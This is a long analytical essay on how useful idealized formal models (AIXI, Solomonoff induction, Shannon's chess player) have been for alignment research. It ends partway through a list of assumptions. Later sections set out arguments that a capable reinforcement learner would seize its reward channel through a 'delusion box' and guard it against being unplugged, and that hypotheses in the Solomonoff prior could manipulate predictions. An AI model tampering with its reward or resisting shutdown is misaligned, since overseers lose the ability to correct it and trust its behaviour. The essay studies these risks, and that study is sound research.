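# The track record of idealized formal models in AI alignment research

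## What the method is and how its record can be judged

In AI alignment research, an idealized model is a formal model of an agent or reasoner with unlimited, or nearly unlimited, computing power. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the ends their designers intend, and most of it now consists of experiments on existing systems. A smaller branch, agent foundations, seeks a mathematical theory of agents and reasoning as a basis for alignment, and much of its mathematics concerns machines that nobody could ever build. The best known is AIXI, an agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. Before each action, AIXI weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. Researchers who study these models hope that results about them will help make real systems safe, and the work has gone on long enough to check how much they have helped.

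An *agent* is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, and everything else is its *environment*. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes the usual set-up as a loop in which the agent sends out an action and the environment sends back an observation and a *reward*, a number that measures success. *Reinforcement learning* is the family of methods that adjust an agent's behaviour so that it collects more reward. Theorists often work instead with *utility*, a score for each possible outcome, whether or not any signal conveys it. An ideal agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility, the sum over all outcomes *o* of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome given the action and U(*o*) is the outcome's utility.

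That sum can be written in one line, but computing it for any interesting environment would take longer than the age of the universe. *Unbounded analysis* ignores computing time. A researcher writes down a program, assumes a computer with unlimited speed and memory, and, instead of running the program, proves what it would do. Researchers usually make other simplifications too. For example, the agent may be outside its world, like a person playing a video game, or may know all the world's rules in advance.

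### Poe, Shannon and Deep Blue

Advocates of the method usually justify it with an example from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, and correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside it. He based part of his case on stagecraft and the rest on an argument that no machine could play chess at all. Poe reasoned that each step in Charles Babbage's calculating machine follows necessarily from the last, whereas in chess no move follows necessarily from the position, and the opponent's reply is even less determined. Wheels and gears, he argued, could therefore never choose a move.

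Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published the refutation in 1950. His procedure lists every legal move from the current position, every reply to each of those, and so on until every line of play ends, as it must because a game counts as drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. This produces an enormous tree whose tips are wins, losses and draws. The procedure then works backwards from the tips. A position is won if the player to move can reach a position that is won for them, lost if every move leads to a win for the opponent, and drawn otherwise. Repeating this up to the root identifies a perfect move, and every step is as mechanical as anything in Babbage's engine.

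No computer can search every possible game of chess, since Shannon estimated that there are around 10<sup>120</sup> of them. His 1950 paper also described what a real machine could do, such as searching a few moves ahead and judging the resulting positions by the balance of pieces. It took another 47 years and several new ideas before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. One of those ideas was alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot affect the choice of move.

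Shannon's perfect chess player was useless as a program. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues that its value lay in the concepts of trees and backtracking, without which nobody could explain why a practical chess heuristic should work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to develop similar concepts for general intelligence.

### Whoever cannot solve it with unlimited power

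The general argument runs like this: whoever cannot solve a problem with unlimited computing power cannot solve it with less.

Taken literally, this is close to a truism. Any program that runs on a laptop also runs on an infinitely fast computer, so a problem that no program can solve on the faster machine can't be solved on the laptop either. But researchers rarely prove that no program exists. They observe that nobody knows how to write one, which is a much weaker premise, and machine learning routinely solves problems that nobody knows how to program by hand. Nobody can write down a rule that identifies cats in photographs, as Soares and Fallenstein themselves point out, yet a system can learn to do it from examples.

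The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian nonprofit where Soares and Fallenstein worked, had a reply to this in a 2015 essay on its approach. It argued that anyone who can score the answers already has an unbounded solution. That solution treats every program up to some length as a hypothesis about where the scores come from, discards those that contradict the observations, weights the rest by simplicity, and takes whatever action they predict will score best. On this view, training a network on cat pictures approximates, with far less computation, a brute-force method that people already understand. I think the reply works, but it narrows the argument a good deal, to problems where nobody can say what to score.

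The method also fails where assuming unlimited computing power changes the problem. In cryptography, two strangers can agree on a secret key over a public line because certain calculations, such as factoring very large numbers, take an eavesdropper too long. With unlimited computing power, the eavesdropper would finish instantly. A theorist who assumed such power would correctly prove that the problem has no solution under that assumption, but the proof wouldn't apply to real eavesdroppers. Something similar can happen with agents. If two agents each try to predict the other by complete simulation, neither ever finishes, while two limited agents make rough guesses and act on them.

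In other cases, assuming unlimited computation makes the problem too easy. Consider how an agent could trust a successor it has designed. With unlimited computation, the agent can simulate the successor exactly and approve or reject it based on everything it would do. This teaches nothing, because the difficulty was trusting a successor too complex to simulate. Advocates of unbounded analysis know this pitfall well, and they treat a paper that was suspiciously easy to write as one warning sign. Their remedy is to state exactly what the simplification removed and make it a new requirement. In this example, the solution must work even if the first agent is no bigger than the second.

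They also warn against hiding the hard part in an undefined term. Suppose a theory of chess relies on G(*m*), the "ideal goodness" of a move *m*. A programmer could write the code that draws the board and reads the player's moves, use random numbers as a placeholder for G, and discover only at the end that nobody has said how to compute it. Similarly, for an agent that might damage its own hardware, a theorist can add a term for "the expected utility of all effects on the agent's own workings" without saying how to compute it. The test for this mistake is to ask for a program that would run on a big enough computer. This test cannot catch errors that appear only when a program is run, and the programs in this field are never run.

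### How MIRI chose its problems

MIRI used the argument to choose research topics. It asked what it would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler", for instance with vast computing power and a very simple goal. From these problems, it selected those that researchers could work on mathematically right away, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve, and that people would have to solve before they could safely hand them to a machine.

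Its main example was a computer the size of Jupiter, with access to factories and laboratories and the goal of making as much diamond as possible. The brute-force recipe fails here because each of its hypotheses is a sealed program that predicts what the agent will observe, with nothing inside labeled as a carbon atom. The agent can search for the plan that leads to the highest sensor reading, but this differs from searching for the plan that leads to the most diamond. Even if the agent identified the atoms, it would have to identify them again after learning that atoms consist of smaller particles. In 2015 nobody could write a diamond-maximizing program for a computer of any size, which MIRI saw as a gap in understanding rather than a shortage of hardware.

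To argue that filling such gaps would help with real systems, MIRI cited the precedents of Alan Turing and Alonzo Church on computation, Andrey Kolmogorov on probability, and Shannon on chess. These are real successes, but estimating a success rate would also require counting the foundational programmes that failed. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that application has often come before theory, and even that poorly understood heuristics might produce a superintelligent machine. They argued only that a machine built that way would be unlikely to share human interests, and that theory should come first where mistakes kill people.

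Both texts illustrate the danger with a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell had an evolutionary algorithm design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of its solutions turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Both texts conclude from this that testing alone is not enough. But the experiment is also awkward for theorists. A simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant would have had no radio waves, so the trick would never have appeared. An idealized model has the same limitation, because it too includes only the features that seemed relevant.

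### Models to build and models to predict with

People use these models for different purposes, and the purpose affects what counts as success. Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo whom Hutter advises, drew the main distinction in *Modeling versus Implementation* (2025). Some theorists hope that engineers will eventually turn their mathematics into code. Wyeth mostly wants a model that predicts how very capable agents will behave, whoever builds them and however they work inside. A commenter below the post turned the distinction into a scale with four steps:

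1. The theorems cover the exact algorithm in the AI, and software can check them against the code.
2. The theorems, or at least conjectures, cover an algorithm that is feasible in theory but impractical. The real code stays very close to it, and there are good arguments that the differences do no harm.
3. The real algorithm resembles the ideal one about as much as DQN resembles Q-learning.
4. The ideal is something like AIXI. It has little direct resemblance to the real algorithm, but there is some reason to expect similar properties.

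Q-learning illustrates the third step. It keeps a table that holds, for each situation and action, an estimate of the reward to come, and it corrects the estimates with experience. Under suitable conditions, it provably converges on the best behaviour. DQN, which DeepMind used to play Atari games in the 2010s, replaces the table with a neural network, and the proof no longer applies. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) reports that performance often depends more on settings than on an algorithm's mathematical properties. It gives the example of DQN, which improved significantly when researchers replaced the routine that adjusts the network's weights.

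The commenter thought that safety work should aim as near the first step as possible. Another participant doubted that anyone would get beyond the third or fourth. A commenter who had helped with a paper on how this kind of research might be useful disputed the history. The commenter denied that MIRI's researchers had a plan to build such agents, and said the researchers were trying to find out what they did not know. *Scrying, Modeling, and Nerdsnipe* (2026), a later post by Wyeth, is closer to that view and considers mathematics as a way to find ideas that nobody has had yet.

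Wyeth is fairly comfortable using abstract models to predict that an alignment plan will fail, but much less comfortable using them to conclude that one will work. That seems right, since one counterexample is enough to show that a plan fails, while a guarantee has to cover every case. But a predicted failure also depends on the real system having the property that causes the failure in the model, and it is far from obvious that today's systems do.

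Those systems are mostly language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text and have billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first have the network guess each next word or word fragment in a huge quantity of writing. After each batch of guesses, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answers more probable. The resulting model continues text fluently but follows instructions unreliably, so developers train it further on examples of good answers, and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and each gets a score from human raters, a second network that imitates the raters, or an automatic check such as whether code passes its tests. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers never write a utility function into the model, and it receives no reward in ordinary use.

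*Modeling versus Implementation* points out that AIXI, by contrast, explicitly plans to maximize future reward at every step. AIXI Labs, a safety research group that Wyeth helped launch in July 2026, believes that agents which keep learning over long horizons will converge towards some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful. The group says this claim still needs to be made rigorous, and it is unsure how closely such agents would converge or by what path.

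### Five kinds of transfer

*Transfer* here means using a result from an idealized model to build, test or understand a real AI system. Concepts, predictions, impossibility results, designs and guarantees can all transfer, and older sciences have examples of each.

Shannon's 1948 theory of communication let senders encode messages in blocks of any length and ignored the delay and computation this would require. Engineers took from it the *concepts* of the bit and of a channel's capacity, which they apply to lines that use ordinary codes. Idealized models can also yield *predictions*. Edmond Halley used Newton's simplified mechanics to predict that the comet of 1682 would return around the end of 1758, and an amateur astronomer in Saxony saw it that Christmas.

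Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop, even with unlimited memory and time. Because of this *impossibility result*, developers of bug-finding software don't aim for a perfect tool and instead choose between false alarms and missed bugs. *Designs* can take longer to be put to use. In the early 1960s Robert Gallager invented a family of error-correcting codes that were too demanding for the hardware of the time. Engineers largely ignored them for three decades, but 5G phones now use them.

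The *guarantee* is the most demanding of the five. Shannon proved that a message stays secret, even from an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power, if the sender combines it with a random key as long as the message and uses the key only once. In the 1940s Soviet agencies sent messages with keys of this kind, but some of the key pages had duplicates, and American codebreakers read part of the traffic. The theorem was correct, but its assumption that keys are never reused was false. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a plan for proving things about the alignment of AI designs, accepts the same limit. A proof reduces the problem to confidence in the model's assumptions, and a provably secure protocol does not protect a user whose password is their birthday. A single false assumption may invalidate a guarantee, whereas a concept can still be useful when the model matches the world very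 poorly. Nothing on the fourth step of the scale can therefore provide a guarantee.

### Three tests

To count in the method's favour, a result should do more than resemble, in hindsight, something that later happened, because theorems like that are easy to find. Three tests help judge whether a result meets this standard.

The first question is whether someone derived the result before anyone observed the phenomenon. Once the answer is known, a theorist can choose assumptions that lead to it. A result derived afterward may still explain something, but it is weaker evidence that the method can predict.

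Another test is use, meaning whether a result led anyone who builds or tests systems to do something differently, such as change a design or run an experiment they would otherwise have skipped. A citation in an introduction does not show this. Failing the test does not refute a result, especially one about machines that do not exist yet. Soares and Fallenstein meant their work to be useful whether smarter-than-human systems were ten years away or a hundred.

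The hardest test of a formal model is whether experiment or informal argument would have produced the same insight just as soon. This cannot be tested directly, but there is usually some evidence. For example, experimenters may have found the same thing without knowing the theory, or an informal essay may have made the point years earlier.

Shannon's chess player does less well on these tests than its reputation suggests. It came decades before Deep Blue, which did search trees. But mathematicians had been analysing games backwards from their endings since before the Second World War, and Turing was working on a chess program at about the same time as Shannon. Anyone programming the game would probably have thought of looking ahead fairly soon, and programmers could use only the practical part of Shannon's paper. The theory of computation, which Shannon had and Poe lacked, may be a better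 example. Church and Turing worked it out in the 1930s, assuming unlimited time and memory, before there was an electronic computer to apply it to.

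## Solomonoff induction and prediction by neural networks

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is a method for predicting the next symbol of any sequence. AIXI uses it for prediction. Solomonoff induction resembles a language model more closely than most ideals in this field do, because both take a sequence and give probabilities for what comes next. It is therefore the idealized model most likely to help explain existing systems.

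### The prior and its error bound

Suppose the data is a string of 0s and 1s, which can encode text, sound or camera images. The hypotheses are programs for a universal machine *U*, a computer that can run any program if it has enough time and memory. A program fits a string *x* if its output begins with *x*. The *Solomonoff prior* gives the string the weight

*M*(*x*) = Σ 2<sup>−ℓ(*p*)</sup>, summed over every program *p* that fits *x*,

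where ℓ(*p*) is the length of the program in bits. This is also the chance of getting *x* by feeding the machine coin flips as its program, since any particular 10-bit program comes up once in 2<sup>10</sup> tries.

The probability that the next bit is 1 is *M*(*x*1) divided by *M*(*x*). Infinitely many programs fit any string, but suppose only two do, one 10 bits long and the other 20. The 10-bit program then has 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 times the weight of the 20-bit program. If the 10-bit program outputs 1 next and the 20-bit program outputs 0, the predictor gives 1 a probability of 1,024/1,025, about 99.9%. If the next bit turns out to be 0, the 10-bit program no longer fits the string, and the 20-bit program determines every later prediction.

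Solomonoff induction makes few mistakes when a short program generates the data. Suppose the program is *N* bits long. Each time the predictor favours the wrong bit, programs with at least half of the remaining weight drop out. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below the true program's weight of 2<sup>−*N*</sup>, so this can happen at most *N* times. If a 1,000-bit program prints a trillion bits, the predictor guesses at most 1,000 of them wrong.

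Solomonoff proved a similar result for sources that involve chance. Let μ be any source that a program with access to coin flips could imitate, and let *K*(μ), its *Kolmogorov complexity*, be the length of the shortest such program. The squared differences between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones, added up over an infinitely long sequence, have an expected total of at most *K*(μ) × ln 2. Because this total is finite, the differences must shrink towards zero, so the predictions converge on the true probabilities. The theorem assumes only that the source is computable.

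### Why nobody can run it

Nobody can calculate *M* exactly, because that would require knowing which programs will eventually print the next bit, and Turing's result on halting rules this out. Running more programs for longer gives estimates that eventually settle on the right prediction, but there is no way to tell how close any estimate is.

Every computable predictor, however clever its algorithm, fails on some computable sequence, and this includes language models. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can build an infinite sequence by repeatedly computing the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and adding the less likely one. The sequence is computable because this procedure computes it, yet the predictor never gives the correct bit more than an even chance.

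The prior also depends on the choice of universal machine, since a program may be short in one language and long in another. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running an interpreter, so switching machines adds at most the interpreter's length to a program. Theorists call this length a constant because it doesn't grow with the data, but it can be large. A 1,000-bit interpreter can change a hypothesis's weight by a factor of up to 2<sup>1,000</sup>. Sterkenburg points out that for a particular sequence, the gap between two machines can be arbitrarily large. The error bound holds for every machine, but it does little to constrain the next prediction from a modest amount of data.

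### Training networks on random programs

Calculating the prior is impossible, but sampling from it is almost easy and can be done by feeding coin flips to a universal machine and recording its output. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) combined this with a known fact about training: when networks learn to predict the next symbol in sequences from many sources, as language models do, the best possible network makes the same predictions as an ideal Bayesian reasoner who knows how common each source is. If the sources are random programs, that reasoner is Solomonoff's predictor.

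A team at Google DeepMind wrote a programming language with seven instructions and ran each random program for at most 1,000 steps, with 200 memory cells and up to 256 symbols of output. It trained five kinds of network on the programs' output, including transformers, the design behind language models. Larger networks predicted better. All the networks beat a baseline calculated from the programs that produced the sequences, although the baseline was loose. On 15 algorithmic tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings, transformers trained only on random programs showed a small gain in accuracy.

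Grau-Moya and colleagues could not compare any network with the true Solomonoff predictor, since nobody can compute it. They could compare networks with an exact ideal predictor for a much simpler family of sources, in which each symbol depends only on the last few. The largest transformer trained on these sources matched the ideal almost perfectly, but transformers did badly on sequences four times longer than those in training. The researchers wrote that they "cannot guarantee that our neural networks mimic SI's universality" (SI is Solomonoff induction).

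Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, tried a similar idea on real text, using small neural networks with random weights instead of random programs. Each network turned noise into a string with some structure, and Bloem passed many of these strings through further random networks, which added more structure. Bloem then trained a transformer on about 20 million of the strings and no human writing.

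Random guessing in this set-up has a loss of 8 bits per character. The transformer did better than that on everything Bloem tried, including Wikipedia, a German book and the source code of Linux. On the real-world data, it improved with size and also beat a simple statistical model that predicts each character from the few before it. But the simple model did better on most of the artificial tests. The transformer never mastered even the simple pattern of six random bits followed by the same six in reverse.

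Bloem then trained a pretrained model further on Wikipedia or Linux code. It reached a given level of performance about a million examples sooner than a network trained from scratch, though both reached roughly the same final performance. Saving those million examples took 20 million synthetic ones, so the method is worthwhile only if one round of pretraining serves many tasks. Bloem also tried generating the data with Grau-Moya's universal machine, which worked less well than the random networks, possibly because graphics chips run networks faster, so each string contained more computation.

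In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tested how much the prior contributes. They jointly trained one transformer to write programs and another to predict the programs' output, rewarding the first for programs that helped the second make progress. For comparison, they trained another predictor on programs from a fixed distribution that, much like Solomonoff's prior, favours short programs.

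Models trained on the fixed distribution did much worse. They improved more slowly on text, images and sound, and showed little *in-context learning*, the ability to learn a task from examples in the input without changing the weights. Models trained with the adaptive program writer reached almost 100% accuracy on reversing strings and recalling paired items. One reason for the difference is that most random programs produce uninteresting output. Among 164 million samples from the fixed distribution, the researchers found no program that printed the Fibonacci numbers or a geometric series. The program writer produced programs for both within 512 rounds of training. These models had fewer than 25 million weights, and training on hand-designed grammars still worked better for text and code.

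This result is awkward for unbounded analysis. As Cowsik and colleagues point out, a predictor with unlimited computing power doesn't need to look for useful programs in advance, because it can try all of them every time. The idealized model gave them a space of programs to search, but the improvement came from deciding where to look, a problem that doesn't exist in that model.

### Belief states inside a transformer

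In a different experiment, described in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked inside the network. They began with a process that moves at random between three hidden states and prints A, B or C at each step. An observer who knows the rules but sees only the letters can assign a probability to each state and update these beliefs by Bayes' rule after every letter. The three probabilities add up to one, so each set of beliefs can be plotted as a point in a triangle. When the researchers plotted all the beliefs that an ideal observer could reach, the points formed a fractal.

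They trained a small transformer to predict the letters and recorded 64 numbers from its last layer for every input. They then fitted a linear map from those 64 numbers to the observer's three probabilities, and the map's outputs formed the fractal. Because a flexible enough fit can produce almost any pattern, they also repeated the fit after shuffling the sets of probabilities among the inputs, and the outputs collapsed to a point in the middle. When they fitted the map on 20% of the data, it still worked on the other 80%.

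Their other process prints two random bits and then a third that depends on both. An ideal observer of this process can hold different beliefs that give the same prediction for the next bit and differ only about later ones. The transformer kept many of these distinctions, although it was trained only to predict the next bit. Distances between its internal states matched distances between the ideal beliefs closely (an *R*² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect) and distances between next-bit predictions much less well (0.31). For this process, the researchers found the pattern only when they combined all the layers.

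This experiment is a better test of theory than most, because the researchers knew what shape to expect before they looked. But the theory came from computational mechanics, a field that grew out of the study of chaotic systems, rather than from Solomonoff. The ideal observer also had only one small process to track, with between three and five hidden states. Updating three probabilities takes a few multiplications, so the experiment supports using ideal Bayesian reasoners as models but does not show any need for unlimited computing power. With natural language, the beliefs would have more dimensions than the network has room for, so the network would have to compress them, and the experiment does not show how. The researchers also did not test whether the network carries out Bayes' rule.

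### How much the ideal explains

Some researchers think Solomonoff induction explains why neural networks learn as well as they do. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) begins with a function that maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range, and is known to map 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it maps 0 to 0, but exactly as many of the functions that fit map 0 to 9, including a fairly simple cubic. Averaged over all the functions that fit, no method does better than guessing. The past success of simple rules doesn't settle the matter, because that success is itself a pattern that might not continue. Any learner that succeeds must therefore start with a preference that it did not get from data.

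Ebtekar of AIXI Labs and two co-authors propose preferring short programs. To deal with the choice of machine, they let the programs look up everything the learner already has access to, like a computer with an internet connection. They prove that, up to a constant, another predictor can outperform theirs only to the extent that its code contains extra information about the data. AIXI Labs suspects that academic learning theory has been of little practical use for understanding deep learning because academics largely abandoned this branch of mathematics.

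The account of in-context learning is appealing. A language model's training text comes from many sources, such as recipes, court records and computer code. To predict well, the network has to infer the kind of text from the opening lines and adjust its predictions. Pedro Ortega and colleagues set out the general result in 2019, a year before GPT-3 made in-context learning famous, though experimenters had already built small networks that learned this way by 2016.

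However, this explanation works for any mixture of sources, whether or not the sources are programs or short programs get more weight. Sterkenburg raises a similar doubt about the prior. The convergence proof needs every computable hypothesis to have some weight, and it is unclear what the preference for simplicity adds. Any predictor that does well on a wide enough range of data will look like an approximation to Solomonoff induction, however it works internally. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects even the loose comparison in its title.

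To explain more about neural networks, the theory would have to predict which mistakes they make. Grau-Moya and colleagues found that their networks had more trouble with sequences from longer programs, but almost any theory of learning would predict that. The theory is even harder to test when programs are allowed to look up information. Ebtekar and colleagues let that information include a trained network's own weights, and relative to those weights, whatever the network does is simple. They call their evidence preliminary and leave open whether networks favour short programs in general. At present, the evidence better fits the sceptical reading, in which the part of the theory that explains in-context learning is ordinary Bayesian reasoning about a mixture.

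The claim that a predictor "approximates" Solomonoff induction is also weaker than it sounds. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies predictors whose average loss is very close to the ideal. Such a predictor could match the ideal everywhere except after one opening string, which occurs in one of every 2<sup>30</sup> sequences, and guess at random for the million symbols that follow it. Its average loss would rise by less than a thousandth of a bit, but in an environment that always begins with that string, it would be useless for those million symbols.

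Li and Teng prove that the extra error is tiny when averaged over all environments, but in a given environment it can grow in proportion to 2<sup>*K*</sup>, where *K* is the environment's complexity. So even an excellent network loses most of Solomonoff's guarantee. This is a serious loss for safety because a guarantee would be most useful in unusual situations.

### Agents inside the hypotheses

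The best-known result about the Solomonoff prior in alignment research is Paul Christiano's 2016 argument that intelligent beings inside the hypotheses could manipulate the predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) develops this argument at length.

The argument starts from the fact that the Solomonoff prior penalizes programs for their length but not for their running time. Some universes may have laws simple enough for a short program to simulate them, and intelligent life may evolve in a few of these. Its members might realize that people elsewhere make important decisions with the Solomonoff prior. They could then produce a string of bits at some conspicuous place in their own universe. A program that simulates this universe and reads off the string is one of the hypotheses in the prior. The beings could make the string match our observations up to a crucial moment, and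 then continue it in whatever way serves them.

Such a program matters only if it is shorter than the honest one. The honest program has to describe our universe and specify which of its many possible sensors produced the data. The manipulators can choose a place that takes few bits to describe, and can concentrate on the few sensors whose readings affect important decisions. If their program is 10 bits shorter overall, it gets 1,024 times the weight of the honest one.

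*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes how this could do harm. People ask the predictor what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year, so they can have the answer today. If the manipulators' programs dominate, the people act on an answer the manipulators wrote.

Wyeth long doubted that this was an attack, arguing that if correct reasoning gives a high probability to being in a simulation whose owners are about to interfere, people should believe it too, and the prior is not mistaken. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) partly reversed that view. A commenter on the post argued that the problem belongs to decision theory, because manipulators gain nothing from someone who will never do what they want, so a firm policy of ignoring them removes their motive. The obvious objection, also raised there, is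 that an agent needs a model of its situation before it can apply any policy, and that model comes from the prior.

A more practical objection is that the manipulators have a reason to act only if somebody makes decisions with the prior, and nobody can compute it. Real networks are also poorly suited to simulating them, because a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each symbol, far too little to run a universe until intelligent beings evolve in it. A very capable system might still reason about such beings without simulating them, and act on its conclusions. No experiment appears to have found anything like this in a trained model.

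The broader worry that does apply to neural networks is that training searches through an enormous number of possible programs and may settle on one that pursues its own goals. But alignment researchers can argue for this from what training rewards and what it leaves undetermined, without the Solomonoff prior or simulated universes.

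## AIXI and reward tampering

Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's predictor, which only observes, into AIXI, an agent that also chooses actions and receives rewards. Theorists have used AIXI to argue that a capable enough reinforcement learner will take control of whatever delivers its reward, even if it does its task worse as a result. This is one of the best-known predictions in alignment research.

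### The decision rule

At step *k*, with *m* as the last step it cares about, AIXI takes the action

*a*<sub>k</sub> = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (*r*<sub>k</sub> + … + *r*<sub>m</sub>) × *w*.

Each "max" runs over the actions available at one step, and each Σ runs over the observations and rewards that might follow. The bracket holds the total reward from now until step *m*. The last factor, *w*, is the weight of one complete possible history. It is the sum of 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup> over every program *q* that prints exactly that history's observations and rewards when given its actions as input, where ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits. This is the Solomonoff prior, extended to programs that respond to an agent's actions.

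AIXI's formula alternates max and Σ as Shannon's chess tree alternates between players, with an uncertain environment in place of the opponent. AIXI works backwards from step *m*, averaging over the environment's possible responses and choosing the best action at each step.

Suppose an agent faces two buttons, and only two programs fit everything it has seen. Under the 10-bit program, the left button gives a reward of 0.5 and the right button gives nothing. Under the 12-bit program, the left button gives 0.5 and the right button gives 1. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the longer one gets a probability of 1/5. With one step left, the agent presses left, for a reward of 0.5 instead of an expected 0.2. With ten steps left, pressing left every time gives a total reward of 5. Trying the right button once, then staying with whichever button is better, gives 10 if the longer program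 is true and 4.5 if it isn't, for an expected total of 5.6. The agent therefore tries the right button, as it would whenever more than four steps remained.

The rule ignores computing limits, since it considers every program and searches every future. It also treats the agent as separate from its world rather than embedded in it, so no hypothesis describes the machine that AIXI runs on. AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer, because none of its hypotheses implies that this would stop it from acting. Critics call this the anvil problem. *Open Problems in AIXI Agent Foundations* says such flaws are seriously exaggerated and reports that a simple extension seems to solve the anvil problem in practice.

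AIXI can model many forms of reward tampering even though it leaves itself out of its model of the environment. Its reward comes from outside, so its hypotheses can include the equipment that delivers the reward, such as a camera or cable, and the person who enters the score. AIXI cannot represent a change to its own code, so theorists had to add that separately.

### Bad priors and a small approximation

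No agent can expect more reward than AIXI when reward is averaged over all programs using AIXI's own weights, but this is true almost by definition. Jan Leike and Hutter examined how meaningful this guarantee is in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), and Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes three priors that make the agent misbehave drastically.

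The *dogmatic prior* favours worlds in which any departure from some fixed policy leads to zero reward for ever. The policy can be as simple as always pressing the left button. AIXI follows it as long as the rewards it expects don't fall too close to zero, so it never learns that departing would not have ended its rewards. Under the *indifference prior*, each program comes with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's early actions before they take effect. Averaged over all the strings, every action has the same effect, so an agent that cares only about those early steps has no reason to prefer any of them. The *Gödel prior* stops a version of AIXI with limited computing time from acting at all.

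Solomonoff's predictor recovers from a poor choice of universal machine because it receives the next bit whether or not it guessed correctly. An agent such as AIXI sees only the consequences of the actions it took, so a bad prior can mislead it forever. Any claim about what AIXI would do therefore assumes a reasonable prior, and theorists have not agreed on what makes a prior reasonable.

AIXI has also served as a blueprint for building agents. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) presented what they called the first computationally feasible approximation. They replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller family of models that predict each bit from a limited number of recent ones, and the full tree of possible futures with random samples of its more promising branches. The agent learned small games such as tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a version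 of Pac-Man in which it saw only part of the maze. The design did transfer to a working agent, but deep learning overtook it within a few years. None of the games gave the agent a way to alter its own score, so they could not test the prediction about tampering.

### The delusion box

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, made the prediction informally on a mailing list apparently in early 2005. According to a page on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research appears, he argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do.

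Ring and Orseau gave the argument a formal setting in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). In their model, observations from the world reach the agent through a "delusion box", which can alter them with any program the agent chooses. Each action therefore has two parts, an ordinary move in the world and a program for the box. The box initially leaves observations unchanged.

A reinforcement learner can program the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Let *P* be the probability the agent gives to the box existing, and *r* the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Its expected average reward is at least *P* if it uses the box and at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*) if it doesn't, since the reward in a world with no box can't exceed 1. Using the box is therefore better once *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). An agent with an *r* of 0.5 switches to using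 the box by the time *P* reaches about 67%, and one with an *r* of 0.9 switches by about 91%.

The weak point in Ring and Orseau's argument is the assumption, made before the algebra, that the agent has already explored enough to give the delusion box as high a probability as the argument needs. An agent with a dogmatic prior might never explore that much.

They also considered agents with other aims. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations uses the box to produce those observations. One that seeks correct predictions uses it to feed itself a predictable sequence. Both can no longer observe the world, whereas the reinforcement learner only has to alter its reward and can still observe everything else. An agent that seeks knowledge mostly leaves the box alone, because it learns nothing from observations it programmed itself.

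Next, Ring and Orseau let the world read and rewrite the agent's code. They considered a special case where the agent either stays as it is or becomes a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and gets no reward. An optimal reinforcement learner with a delusion box gets full reward as long as its code is intact, so it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. This makes the prediction more alarming, because such an agent has a reason to guard the box against anyone who might unplug it. The argument is only partly rigorous, and Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs.

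To remedy this, Bill Hibbard suggested in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that designers define the agent's utility over its model of the world instead of over its inputs. The agent would then gain nothing by falsifying its camera input. But the designers would have to find the things they care about inside a model that the agent learned for itself, the same difficulty that arose with MIRI's diamond maximizer.

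### Six assumptions

In 2022 Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne published the most careful version of the argument, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Cohen explained it in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, titled *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

The argument begins by granting the designers something impossible, a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. On the *distal* hypothesis, the reward is the number on the box. On the *proximal* hypothesis, it is the number that the camera sees. The argument needs six assumptions:

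1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings, including the origin of its reward, at least as well as a person does.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it experiments when the information is worth the cost.
3. It does not start with a strong bias towards the distal hypothesis.
4. An experiment that separates the two hypotheses is cheap.
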